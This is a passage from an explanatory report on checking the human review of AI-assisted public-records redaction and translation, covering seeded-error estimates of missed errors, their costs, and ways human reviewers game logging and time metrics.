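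- estimated real errors = 28 / 0.70 = 40
- estimated real errors remaining = 40 − 28 = 12

The figure of 12 is an estimate. Allowing for chance in both counts, the number of remaining errors could plausibly be from about 3 to 25. The estimate also doesn't show where those errors are, so an office that can't accept 12 needs someone else to read the files again.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer is as likely to catch a seeded error as a real one. If the seeded errors are easier to catch and she catches only 40% of the real ones, there were 70 real errors and 42 remain. An extreme case comes from police work. The ACLU (2024), an American civil-liberties group, describes an option in Axon's software that inserts silly sentences into draft reports, such as one about a flying squirrel, to check that officers proofread them. If an officer removed every such sentence, the formula would give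 an estimate of zero remaining errors. This would show only that the officer looked at the text, and she might still have missed a sentence that attributed a threat to the wrong man.

The total can also be wrong if the reviewer catches some kinds of error more often than others. Suppose that 25 of the 50 seeded errors were unmarked phone numbers and 25 were job descriptions that identified someone. The reviewer caught 24 of the phone numbers but only 11 of the descriptions. Of the 28 real errors she caught, 12 were phone numbers and 16 were descriptions.

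- estimated real phone-number errors = 12 × 25 / 24 = 12.5
- estimated real description errors = 16 × 25 / 11 = about 36.4
- estimated real errors remaining = 48.9 − 28 = about 21

The same review now seems to have left 21 errors instead of 12, nearly all of them in the descriptions. An office should therefore calculate the rate separately for each kind of error that matters, although this requires more seeded errors.

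The best seeded errors are copies of mistakes the office has made before, such as those found through appeals and complaints. For translation, a colleague could remove a "not" from a correctly translated sentence. For redaction, she could remove one of the software's correct marks and see whether the officer restores it. To test the people who read search samples, she could add documents that experts have already found to be relevant. Reviewers should know that the office seeds errors, but not on which days.

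A seeded error can do harm if it stays in the file. The colleague who plants the errors has to keep a list and reverse each one the reviewer missed, and the software should block the release until every seeded error is out of the file. Using copies of old files, mixed into the queue but never sent to anyone, would be safer still. The office should also count how many correct passages the reviewer changes, since a reviewer who blacks out every name will catch every seeded name.

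### What this costs, and how people get round it

In the scooter case, the substantive review takes about 140 hours, including five for the lawyer and the final check, while the nominal review takes about two and a half. Few offices could spend 140 hours on every request. The Virginia Coalition for Open Government, summarising a newspaper report, describes a cost estimate for a Michigan public-records request that included 19 hours of staff time at $46.36 an hour, plus $739.50 for a "FOIA review tool." At that hourly rate, the substantive review of the scooter request would cost about $6,500 in working time, including the translator's hours, and the nominal review would cost about $116. Neither figure includes software.

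Baron and Wilczek predict that agencies that insist on labour-intensive human review of every request will come to seem archaic. They expect the FOIA community to decide that requiring a person to approve every exemption is riskier than relying on AI. People would then work in a "meta" loop, validating and auditing the process as a whole, though not necessarily each request. They concede that no current redaction software is good enough to use without human quality control.

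They are probably right about many routine records, and most of the scooter documents may need only a quick look. An audit of the whole process would also have been the best way to discover that the search software was missing Vietnamese letters, but it could easily have overlooked the one letter that identified Hạnh. The agency could save time on the routine emails, for instance by approving simple redactions in batches, and spend it on the 133 letters.

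If an officer spent 15 seconds logging a reason for each of 2,400 redactions, she would need ten hours, a fifth of the time allowed for redaction. She would also soon start pasting the same phrase. The software should therefore automatically record the version, the time and the pages opened, and the officer should have to write a reason only where she has used her judgement.

A complete log contains the text that the agency withheld, and possibly a note that Hạnh is an informant, so the agency must protect it at least as carefully as the original files. The public may also ask for the log, since Baron and Wilczek count AI agents' interaction logs among the government records of the future.

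When managers reward a figure in the log, reviewers may change how they behave. If managers expect officers to override 3% of suggestions, an officer who has found nothing wrong can replace "begin" with "start" in a few translations. Recording changes of meaning separately from changes of style makes this less tempting. Someone should also check a sample of the changes, because an officer trying to look busy may withhold a harmless sentence and call it a correction.

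Reviewers can get around minimum times in a similar way. Software could disable the "approve" button until a page has been open for two minutes, but the officer can answer her email while she waits. Two minutes would also be too long for an almost blank page and too short for a difficult one. Recorded times are better evidence of bad review than of good review. Someone who approved 300 dense pages in ten minutes can't have read them, but someone who kept Hạnh's letter open for 23 minutes may have read it or been doing something else. An office can use suspiciously short times to choose which pages a second person should read, as long as it includes some pages with normal times.
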